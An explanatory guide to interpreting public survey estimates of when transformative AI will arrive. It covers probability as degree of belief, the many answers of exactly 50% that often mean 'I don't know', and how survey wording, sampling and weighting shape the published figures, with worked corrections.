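# How to Interpret Public Probability Estimates of When Transformative AI Will Arrive

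## What a public estimate of AI's arrival is

Since at least 2017, survey researchers have asked ordinary people when machines will match humans at most kinds of work, or how likely this is by a given year. The answers are hard to reconcile. In 2018, the median American saw a 54% chance of such machines within ten years, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI. In 2023, the median American expected "artificial general intelligence" in two years, according to the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found that 72% of Swedes in 2024 thought AI would never do every job as well as people.

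Each answer behind these figures is a lay estimate, meaning a probability or a date from a member of the public with no special knowledge of AI or forecasting. The figures conflict partly because they take different forms. The 54% is a probability for a fixed year, and the two-year figure is a waiting time. The Swedish 72% is the share of people who chose "will not", and none of them had to state how sure they were. The rest of the conflict is harder to explain, because a number on a survey form may reflect a belief or may come from someone with no real opinion.

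### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

Most people who cite these figures care about transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Survey writers generally ask about something narrower instead. They often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do all or almost all tasks better than people, though the wording varies by survey. Some use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no fixed definition.

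The stand-ins describe what machines can do, not how quickly society will change as a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the speed of that change as a separate dispute. One camp notes that earlier general-purpose technologies showed up in economic statistics only after long investment in everything needed to use them, and expects labour opposition and political backlash to slow AI further. The other camp argues that systems this capable could learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use, which would make the historical record a poor guide. Someone who expects HLMI by 2035 may side with either camp, so a reader who treats her date for HLMI as a date for transformation is adding an assumption she never stated.

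### Probability as degree of belief

On the subjective interpretation of probability, a 54% chance that HLMI will exist by the end of 2028 measures how strongly a particular person believes that it will. The number can't be an observed frequency, because the decade happens only once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to define a degree of belief exactly, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the early twentieth century. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if HLMI exists by the end of 2028 and nothing otherwise. A person's degree of belief that HLMI will exist by then is 0.54 if she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 54 cents. Strictly, the prize should be in units of value to her, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey described probability in this sense as a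 measurement of belief "qua basis of action". On this view, someone who believes 54% is ready to act as if 54 cents were a fair price.

The definition assumes that she has exactly one such price, but she may refuse to bet at all. She may also be willing to buy at 20 cents and to sell only at 70, in which case her belief is a range and any single number overstates its precision. The value of the prize can also depend on the event. During the solar eclipse of 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been worthless. A bet on transformative AI has a milder form of the same problem, since nobody knows what a dollar will buy afterwards. Philosophers get around this by asking what price she considers fair, whether or not she ever bets.

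A survey respondent usually has no money at stake, so she loses nothing by giving a probability she would never bet on. She may also not have had a probability in mind until the interviewer asked.

### Not knowing, and chance

*Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a set of experiments on how people state probabilities, illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a bingo player and a juror. The bingo player needs one more number to win, and her uncertainty comes from the random draw. The juror doesn't know whether the defendant committed the crime. Her uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing a fact that is already settled. Uncertainty about AI's arrival mixes the two. Whether today's methods are enough to reach HLMI is a fact that people have yet to find out, while a war or financial crash that halts the work is closer to a random draw.

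The distinction between knowledge and chance affects the probabilities people give. In one of the experiments, about 200 online workers gave probabilities for questions on twelve topics, then rated how knowable and how random each answer was. Their probabilities were on average 36 percentage points away from 50% on questions they saw as matters of knowledge, such as which of two oceans is larger, and 10 points away on football games, which they saw as mostly chance.

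The researchers model this with one formula. Let a person rate the strength of the evidence for a claim and against it. Then

odds she states = (strength for ÷ strength against)^k

where k is her sensitivity to the evidence. At k = 0 she answers 50% whatever the evidence, and the higher k is, the bolder the answer. In a smaller experiment with basketball fans, k came out at about 1.7 for basketball games and 3.4 for the size of US states. Put those values into the formula for someone who feels that the evidence on one side is twice as strong as on the other, and she will state about 77% in the first case and 91% in the second. Two people could therefore read the news about AI in the same way and still report different probabilities, because one thinks of its arrival as a fact to work out and the other as a roll of the dice.

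An answer of exactly 50% does not prove that a person is ignorant of the topic. Across the twelve topics, exact 50s made up 49% of answers about football but only 4% of those about oceans, so people used 50% most where they saw chance at work. The other experiments, which compared fewer topics or varied only the wording or framing of the task, found no reliable difference in the share of exact 50s.

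### Four meanings of "50%"

A survey answer of 50% for the probability of HLMI by 2040 may reflect at least four different things.

A public estimate may be a considered belief. The respondent has weighed reasons on both sides and found them about equally strong. She would give about the same number a month later unless something relevant had happened in between, and she would give a lower number for 2030 and a higher one for 2060. Some of her plans might depend on her estimate, such as what she retrains for.

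Her answer may be a rounded version of a vague belief. She might think the chance is between a third and two thirds, and choose 50 because it is a convenient number and the form accepts only one. An interviewer who let her give a range would quickly find this out. In a whole sample, rounding produces clusters of answers at 10, 25, 50 and 75, with very few at 47 or 53.

An answer of 50% may mean "I have no idea", as "fifty-fifty" often does in ordinary speech. Someone who means this might give 50% for 2030, 2040 and 2060 alike, which no one with a view about timing would do. Researchers can also ask respondents directly whether they meant even odds or didn't know, or offer a "don't know" option and see whether fewer people answer 50%.

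An estimate may instead express a mood: fear of the technology, hope for it, or distrust of the companies that build it. If so, a respondent's answer should depend more on her feelings about AI than on the year in the question, and it should have little to do with anything she does. A mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters may be an example. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. This mismatch is a reason to suspect a mood but falls well short of showing one, because a voter can sincerely expect a disaster and still think that no politician will prevent it, or that it is so far off that rents and prices come first.

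All of these tests need more than the 50% itself. They require asking the same person a second question, asking the same question again later, or looking for signs of the belief in her behavior. Polls that report one number from one question cannot distinguish the four.

### From one person's answers to a group's

When a survey asks how likely transformative AI is to arrive by each of several years, a respondent's answers form a curve. Each figure includes the one before it, so subtraction gives the probability of arrival between two dates. For example, a respondent who gives 20% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2060 puts 30% on arrival between 2030 and 2040 and 20% on arrival between 2040 and 2060.

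| Year | Probability of arrival by then | Probability of arrival since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 50% | 30% |
| 2060 | 70% | 20% |
| Later, or never | | 30% |

Such a curve cannot fall. Suppose she had said 50% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A bettor could sell her the 2030 ticket for 50 cents and buy the 2040 ticket from her for 40. He would be ten cents ahead, and she could never win the money back, because whenever her ticket pays a dollar, his does too. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if they don't allow one.

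The GovAI researchers combined a whole sample's answers into a single curve with a method borrowed from a survey of AI researchers. They fitted a smooth rising curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average crossed 50% in 2026. A gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

A simpler summary is the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, the median is 20% and the mean is 35%, because the 90% answer pulls the mean up. Real samples show this effect in both directions. In the 2018 survey, the median answer for 2068 was 88% and the mean was 80%, because a minority gave low answers and nobody could answer above 100% to offset them. The gap can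 be much larger with dates, and the mean does not exist if anyone answers "never". If five people say two years, two years, five years, thirty years and never, the median is still five years.

Neither summary is the same as the share of people who hold a belief. The policy research firm Public First reports that 55% of Americans believe AI will reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. This is close to the 54% from 2018, but it is a different quantity. The share would be 55% if 55 in every hundred people leaned slightly toward this belief and the other 45 leaned slightly against it, and it would still be 55% if everyone on both sides were certain.

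### Who uses the estimates

Advocates use public expectations to argue for laws. The Sentience Institute, which found short timelines, argued that if people expect such systems within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation soon. Campaign groups use a related figure, the perceived likelihood of harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm if companies develop it without proper safeguards.

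Experiments can test whether expecting AI to arrive soon leads people to support new laws. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 US adults into groups. Each group read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or was given no date. The dates had little effect on support for retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because readers found it more credible. The result is evidence against the idea that announcing an early date will rally the public, but it is weaker evidence about people who came to expect an early date on their own.

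Economists have also begun to collect estimates from the public. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 401 members of the public, along with economists, AI experts and proven forecasters, to divide 100% among three descriptions of AI in 2030. The public gave 41% to slow progress, 41% to moderate progress and 18% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants were told that the descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely it was used. They also forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The public's median forecast for the late 2040s was 2.8% a year overall and 4.5% under rapid progress, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The public thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, but overall still expected the economy to grow at roughly its current rate.

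According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, the public put a 59% probability on moderate or rapid progress and the economists put 61%, but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists.

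## Start with the question that was asked and who answered it

Headlines sometimes misreport the polls they describe. In April 2026 the polling firm YouGov published a survey of 1,000 Americans with the subheading "More than four in five Americans say they use AI every day", but the text below it reported that 81% had used AI at some point and 18% used it daily (YouGov, 2026).

Readers can catch a mistake like this by looking at the questions. For an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, the most important things to check are how the pollsters defined the event, which years they offered, whether people could answer "never" or "don't know", and how they found the people who answered.

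### The 2018 survey of Americans

The 54% chance of HLMI within ten years comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), a survey of 2,000 US adults that YouGov ran online in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Respondents read that HLMI exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than "the median human (today)". These tasks included asking the kind of common-sense questions a travel agent would ask, but excluded those "legally or culturally restricted to humans", such as serving on a jury.

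Taken literally, this is a lower bar than it sounds. The median human cannot perform surgery or land a plane, so a machine could match the median human at those tasks while being far worse than any surgeon or pilot. Most respondents probably pictured a machine as good as a professional. Two people with the same expectations about AI could therefore have given quite different numbers, depending on how closely they read the question.

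All three questions were fixed-year questions, asking how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI published these results, in which a quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile and a quarter at or above the 75th:

| HLMI exists by | 25th percentile | Median | Mean | 75th percentile | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 70% | 13% |
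| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 88% | 14% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 80% | 97% | 16% |

The last column comes from the full questionnaire in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. *Appendix B* also shows that no respondent's recorded answer was 54%. The question's instructions mention a slider, but the answers listed under it are seven ranges, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", plus "I don't know". The researchers scored each range at its midpoint, so 40–60% became 50 and 60–80% became 70.

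The 54% median for 2028 comes from how the researchers handled people who gave no estimate. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, they replaced "don't know" and missing answers with the average of the other answers, which was 54% for 2028. In the full sample, 48% of respondents have a value of 50% or below and 39% have a value of 70% or above. The remaining 13% are the people who gave no estimate, and the median falls among them. Among people who did answer, the median answer was the 40–60% range. Leaving out people who gave no estimate doesn't change the medians for 2038 and 2068.

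The correction is only a few points, but it changes what a reader can conclude. The median American who had an opinion in 2018 thought HLMI within ten years was about as likely as not, and one in eight Americans offered no opinion. Readers also can't tell from the published data whether someone meant 42% or 58%.

The survey did not offer "never" as an answer. A person certain that machines would never reach this level could only choose "less than 5%" for each year, and 2% of respondents chose that for 2068. The Swedish survey with 72% sceptics offered "will not" as an answer. It also asked about every job rather than almost all tasks, in another country and six years later, so the missing option may explain only part of the gap between the two results.

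YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, chosen to match the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers to bring the sample closer to census figures and to the 2016 presidential vote. Neither step adjusted for interest in technology. Of the 2,000, 735 reported computer science or programming experience, which looks high for a cross-section of the country, though people may have understood "experience" loosely. The 195 people with a computer science or engineering degree gave lower estimates on average, 48% against 55% for 2028 and 69% against 81% for 2068. If technical people were over-represented, they probably lowered the public's figures.

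### The 2017 pilot

A year earlier, GovAI tried a different wording in a pilot on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The pilot asked about "human-level AI", meaning systems that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being". The median probabilities were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, which are 5 to 10 points below the 2018 medians.

The definition, the source of respondents and the year all changed between the two surveys, so nobody can tell which change made the results differ. The public expected HLMI decades earlier than AI researchers did, possibly because the researchers were asked a stricter question, about machines better than all humans at all tasks. GovAI argued against this explanation by saying that the pilot had used the researchers' definition and still produced early dates. But the pilot wording GovAI printed asks only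 for the intelligence of an average person, a much lower standard. The pilot therefore can't show what the public would have said about machines that outperform all humans at all tasks.

Researchers themselves give dates decades apart when asked about occupations instead of tasks, which weakens GovAI's other argument, that the gap was too large for definitions to explain. The public may still expect AI earlier than researchers do, but we can't tell from these two surveys how much earlier.

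### A survey without definitions

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey gave people the names of three kinds of AI without defining them. The institute wanted a baseline of what the public takes the words to mean. In 2023 the median answers were two years to AGI, five to human-level AI and five to superintelligence.

Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same or nearly the same thing, so a three-year gap between their forecast dates is odd. Respondents may have understood "general" in its everyday sense. A chatbot that will talk about any subject is already fairly general, and "human-level" sounds more demanding. Without definitions, we also can't tell whether the median forecast from mid-2023, that AGI would arrive by mid-2025, was correct.

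Many people may not have understood the term "AGI" in the AIMS question. In the April 2026 survey with the faulty subheading, YouGov asked people to say, without looking it up, what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% correctly answered "large language model", the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, and 48% said they weren't sure. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41% knew. People can use a tool sensibly without knowing what its initials mean, but the AIMS question depended on people having some idea of what "AGI" stood for.

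People claim much more familiarity with AI than this. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 45% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half said they were highly aware of it, up from 26% in 2022.

An earlier poll shows how a vague idea of AGI can affect people's answers about when it will arrive. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports a Public First poll of 2,052 US adults from March 2023. The average expected date for human-level AGI was between 2023 and 2029, and 28% thought it had already arrived. Yet only 54% believed that AI could play chess at a human level, decades after a computer beat the world champion. Some of those who thought AGI had already arrived must have meant something much weaker than a machine that can do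 what people do.

How a researcher handles answers like "it already exists" also changes the median. Suppose ten people say how many years away AGI is. Two say it already exists, three say never, and the others say 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30 years. If the researcher keeps only the five numbers, the median is 5 years. If she also counts "already exists" as zero, it falls to 3. If she instead adds the "never" answers to the five numbers and counts them as longer than 30 years, it rises to 20. If she includes all ten answers, it is 7.5.

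The Sentience Institute doesn't explain in its summary which of these it did. The choice could matter because 20% of its respondents thought some AIs were already sentient, and people who believe that may well think AGI has arrived too. The 2023 results come from national samples of 1,169 adults in the spring and 1,099 in the summer. The institute also reports that people expected sentient AI significantly sooner in 2023 than in 2021, when it first measured these expectations.

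### Recent polls that ask when, or how likely

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses one of the better questions about dates. The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked it in a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. Respondents could choose "already exists", one of five time spans, the last of them "more than 20 years", "never" or "not sure" (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). They also read full definitions. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems as good as skilled experts "across a wide range of tasks", with seven examples, including diagnosing illness as well as specialist doctors and carrying out business plans over several years. The survey found that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

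But along with the definitions, people read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI. The description of superhuman AI also included a forecast, attributed to many researchers, that it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". The forecast doesn't seem to have persuaded many people, since Bryson Gillette found that few expected a quick step from one to the other. Even so, someone who has just read that these companies are working on expert-level AI will probably expect it sooner than someone who hasn't.

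For comparison, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in late March and early April. It asked how capable AI is at 22 kinds of work, compared with people who do them professionally, both now and "a decade from now". Each respondent was asked about 15 of the 22. The table covers some of them and gives the share of respondents who rated AI at least equal to the professionals.

| Ability | Now | In a decade | "Not sure" about the decade |
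|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% | 16% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% | 22% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% | 16% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% | 16% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% | 22% |

Over half the public expected AI to match professionals within ten years at only five of the 22 tasks. This is very hard to reconcile with the 2025 result, in which about half of Americans expected, within two years, AI that by definition could run a company's strategy. Six months later, a third expected AI to equal people at running a business within ten years. The samples and wordings differed, but both samples were meant to represent the country. The most likely explanation is that people treat "expert-level AI" as a single idea, take its date from the news, and don't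 consider each thing it would have to do. When a question names a task, they are prompted to think about that task. A reader who wants to know what the public expects AI to be able to do should give more weight to the questions about tasks.

The same survey asked how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people "eventually". Ten per cent said it already is, 20% said very likely, 24% said somewhat likely and 19% were not sure. The first three answers add up to 54%. Unlike the 54% from 2018, this is a share of people and has no date. Someone who expects it next spring and someone who expects it in 2300 would both answer "very likely". YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), a daily question from November, asked about problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve and also gave no year.

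The phrase "more intelligent than people" is ambiguous. In another 2026 poll, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of 14 individuals, including politicians, a *Jeopardy!* champion and the respondent. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more people rated above AI than below it. So Americans tend to rate AI at least level with almost any particular person, themselves included, but only one in ten say it is more intelligent than people.

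### Polls about worry and pace

Most of the polls from autumn 2026 do not ask for a date or a probability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

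Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as on how likely or near it is, so such results don't necessarily mean that people think very powerful AI is close. A person who puts the chance of human extinction this century at 2% has good reason to be very concerned, while another may expect superintelligence by 2030 and look forward to it.

Some questions assume that the AI arrives. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the poll, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI if companies built it, and 58% opposed building it. The 61% figure measures beliefs about what would happen if it were built, so it can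 include voters who are sure nobody will ever build it.

A question can mention a number of years without being about timing. In February 2026, Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and 40% said negative, 16% said positive, 31% said equally positive and negative, and 13% were not sure. The 20 years only set the period over which people judged the effect.

Questions about pace measure whether people like the speed of AI development, and the results also depend on whether respondents could answer "not sure". In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents thought AI development was too fast. In October 2026, 64% did in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). However, 19% of the AIMS sample were uncertain, while the three answers in the 2026 poll (too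 fast, about right, too slow) add up to 99%. Among the AIMS respondents who were not uncertain, 60% said "too fast", so the uncertain people alone could account for nearly three quarters of the apparent 15-point rise.

### Who answered

Pollsters recruit people for online surveys in two main ways. For a probability-based panel, they draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invite those people to join. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such a panel for its summer survey of 1,320 adults. Opt-in panels, such as YouGov's, consist of people who signed up on their own, often for small rewards. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew its 1,202 respondents from several other opt-in panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege, and reported a response rate of 7.9%.

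Opt-in samples can be good enough for many purposes. A particular worry with AI polls is that people who fill in online surveys in their spare time probably encounter more AI than people who don't. Weighting can correct a surplus of young people or graduates, but to correct a surplus of people who like technology, the pollster has to know how many of them there are in the country.

The margin of error gives no warning of this. For a share near 50%, the usual formula is

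margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) × √(1 + s²)

where n is the number of respondents and s is the standard deviation of their weights, a measure of how unequally the pollster counts them. For YouGov's survey of 1,099 people, the first part comes to 3.0 points. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 5.0, so one person could count a hundred times as much as another, and s was 0.81. This raises the margin to the 3.8 points that YouGov published, and means that the 1,099 interviews are worth about 660 equally weighted ones. Bryson Gillette's 2025 margin of 2.2 points is what the formula gives for 2,000 people with no allowance for weighting, although the firm did weight its sample. In neither case does the margin include any error from the kind of person who joins a panel.

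Some of those who answer don't read the questions. Paid respondents have a reason to finish quickly, and AI surveys can be long: the summer 2023 AIMS survey had 111 questions. If a share c of the sample clicks at random, then

observed share = (1 − c) × true share + c × random share

where the random share is what pure guessing would produce. Pollsters seldom publish c, but a reader can turn the formula round and ask how large it would have to be to explain a result. Take the 10% who told YouGov that AI is already more intelligent than people. The question had six possible answers, so random clicking gives each about 17%, and 60% of the sample would have had to click at random to produce the whole 10%. That isn't plausible. However, "It already is" stood first on the published list. If everyone saw the answers in that order, a tenth of the sample always clicking the top answer would be enough.

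In the 2018 survey, careless answers would have had the opposite effect, lowering the 80% mean for 2068, because random choices among its seven ranges average exactly 50% for any year. If one answer in ten was careless, the attentive respondents' mean would have been about 83%.

AI-written answers are harder to detect than random clicking, which produces contradictory answers and impossibly fast completion times. A respondent can paste the questions into a chatbot, or run a program that completes whole surveys and collects the rewards. A language model can give consistent answers and pass the trick questions that pollsters use to catch inattentive respondents. The 2018 survey doesn't have this problem, because no chatbot then available could have filled it in convincingly, but later opt-in surveys are vulnerable. AI-written answers would probably make the public look better informed, and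 closer to the experts, than it is, because a chatbot asked when AGI will arrive is likely to repeat what researchers and forecasters have published.

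## Find out how many answers of 50% mean "I don't know"

In the 1990s, researchers studying health surveys found that too many people answered exactly 50% when asked about the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, which kills only a few women in a hundred. This is the heap at 50, meaning more answers of exactly 50% than the answers on either side would lead one to expect. Some respondents may have greatly overestimated the risk, but if that explained the heap, a good number would have said 40% or 60%.

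Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the heap of 50% answers to open-ended questions, which leave people to come up with a number themselves. In two studies, the heap vanished when people saw a scale with the possible answers marked on it. People who really believed the odds were even would have picked 50 on the scale too. The researchers concluded that some people who have no idea think of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and give the number that sounds like it.

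A response scale without a 50% option can remove the cluster of answers at 50%, but it doesn't make respondents better informed. Someone who would have written 50 on a blank line has to choose another number, such as 20 or 70, which may reflect just as little knowledge and be harder to recognize as "I don't know."

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, used a large sample of adolescents and adults to study what makes people answer 50% more often. People gave that answer less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about one person's risk. Children, less educated adults and people with low numeracy (skill in understanding and using numbers) gave it more often. People also gave it more often for events they felt they had little control over.

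Questions about AI's arrival have two of these features. The arrival is a single event, so a pollster can't easily ask what percentage of a population it will happen to, and few members of the public feel they control it. An open-ended question about the probability of HLMI by 2040 should therefore produce many answers of 50%. This prediction comes from research on other risks, and nobody appears to have published a test of it for AI.

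### Asking people what they meant

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their probability of living or dying over the next ten years, and whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Answers of 50% were more likely than other answers to be marked "don't know". Less educated and less numerate people gave 50% as their answer more often, which Bruine de Bruin and Carman attributed, based on a statistical analysis, to their being more likely not to know the chances.

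People may say "I don't know" out of modesty, so the researchers also compared the probabilities with facts about each person. Someone with a real sense of her chances should give a higher probability of dying if she is older, has more diseases or sees more specialists. Answers that people labelled "don't know" had weaker correlations with all three.

This check doesn't work for estimates of AI's arrival. All the respondents are forecasting the same event, so there is no personal fact, such as age or health, to compare their answers with.

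Surveys can also check what people mean by 50% by asking a follow-up question in words. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) describes a result that the economist Michael Hurd reported from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In one round, 23% of the sample gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. Immediately afterwards, 63% of those people said they did not think they were as likely as not to reach that age. So about one in seven people in the whole sample answered 50% and then rejected that answer at the next question.

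The same people contradicted themselves even more often when asked whether the stock market would rise over the next year, probably because most of them knew less about stocks than about their own health. People's knowledge of when AI will arrive is surely closer to their knowledge of stocks, so 63% may underestimate the proportion of 50% answers that mean "I don't know" in an open-ended AI survey.

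### Empty answers at other numbers

In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study began asking people who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure. Economists then left the unsure people out of their analysis. This excludes everyone who has no idea only if they all answer 50%.

Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found that answers of 50% often don't mean "I don't know". He used three rounds of the Survey of Economic Expectations, from July 1999 to March 2001, in which Americans imagined investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. They gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later, then the probability that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, which a program chose using the midpoint of their range.

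A respondent might say that an investment in a fund will be worth at least $600 and at most $1,100. She then gives the probability that it will be worth more than each of several amounts, including $500. Given her earlier answer, she should be almost certain that it will be worth more than $500. If she says 50%, she contradicts herself, and Gouret treats a contradiction this large as a sign that the 50% carries no information.

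To avoid counting too many answers as empty, he made no assumption about the shape of a respondent's beliefs and did not treat the respondent's lowest and highest amounts as strict limits. He could therefore determine little unless the first amount in the questions lay outside the respondent's range, as it did for 72% of respondents. He did not count unclear answers as empty, so his results are limits on the shares, not exact figures.

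Gouret found that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. The 50s made up at most 70% of the empty answers, and most of the other empty answers were round numbers such as 20 or 85. About a tenth of the sample gave round numbers that were too inconsistent to reflect a precise belief but may have reflected a vague one. When Gouret used people's answers to calculate expected returns and perceived risks, the empty answers, including those that weren't 50s, strongly affected the results.

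Suppose 200 people in a survey answer 50%, and 130 of them (65%) have no idea. If those 130 are 70% of all the respondents who have no idea, there are about 186 such respondents, and 56 of them gave other numbers. A researcher who questions only the people who said 50% will identify the 130 but leave the other 56 in the data.

Hurd's 63% and Gouret's 65% are close, even though the methods and topics differ. So most answers of 50% in an open-ended survey on an unfamiliar subject probably don't mean even odds. These figures apply less well to topics that people see as matters of chance, such as football games, where 50% is often a sensible answer.

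### Moving the extra 50s

Researchers who have only the finished data can't ask respondents what they meant by 50%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, offered two procedures for adjusting answers to open-ended questions. In both, the researcher first estimates how many people would have answered 50 if they had seen a numeric scale from 0 to 100%. She subtracts this from the number who did answer 50, then spreads the excess over other answers. As Comerford describes it, the excess goes to the points where answers are unusually rare compared with a smooth curve.

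The total number of answers doesn't change. The idea is that the gaps around 50 exist partly because people who would have chosen a number there on a scale said "fifty-fifty" instead. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues validated the procedures on their own earlier data. They then applied them to judgments by experts on groundwater pollution and on bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean it up, so they thought experts could be prone to the problem too.

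A pollster can measure the excess of 50% answers directly by giving a random half of the sample a blank to fill in and the other half a scale. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second answer 50%, the excess is 18 percentage points.

An invented sample of 1,000 people with that excess shows how much it can matter. In this sample, 480 people answer below 50, 300 answer 50, and 220 answer 80. Of the 300 who answer 50, 180 mean "no idea". The table shows the original sample, the sample after the researcher drops those 180 people, and the sample after she instead moves their answers into the gaps at 40 and 60.

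| Answer | As given | 180 dropped | 180 moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 50% | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 80% | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Mean | 41.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |

In the original sample, the median falls between the 500th and 501st people. Only 480 people answered below 50%, so both of them answered 50%. Without the 180 people who meant "I don't know," the median falls between the 410th and 411th people, who both answered 30%. A newspaper using the original sample would have reported that the typical person sees even odds, although the typical person with an opinion sees a 30% chance.

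Dropping the 180 people assumes they had nothing to report, while moving them assumes they had vague beliefs and would have chosen something near the middle if the question had helped them. The data can't show which is right, and the choice changes the median by 10 points. The mean hardly changes, because 41.2% was already fairly close to 50%.

Dropping these answers doesn't always move the median. If 350 people answered below 50 and 350 above it, with the same 300 at 50, then dropping the 180 would leave 120 at 50 and 350 on each side, so the median would still be 50%. A large heap at 50% therefore doesn't prove by itself that a median of 50% is wrong. The reader needs to know how many answers fall below 50% and how many above.

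### Correcting the mean

Many polls publish only a mean. If a share u of the people who gave a number had no idea, and their answers average 50, then

observed mean = (1 − u) × true mean + u × 50

where the true mean is the mean among people who do have a view. Rearranged, this gives

true mean = (observed mean − 50u) ÷ (1 − u)

The formula has the same form as the one for people who click at random.

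The 2018 survey's means were 54% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 80% for 2068. Suppose that a fifth of respondents had no idea and answered 50%, so that u is 0.2. The true mean for 2028 is then (54 − 10) ÷ 0.8, which is 55%. For 2038 it is 75%, and for 2068 it is 87.5%. Correcting for ignorance makes the public's timeline shorter here, because the people with no idea were pulling down averages that were above 50%.

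The formula moves a mean further from 50%. With u at 0.2, it multiplies the distance from 50% by 1.25. If a sceptical group's mean for some year were 20%, the formula would lower it to 12.5%, and the group's timeline would get longer.

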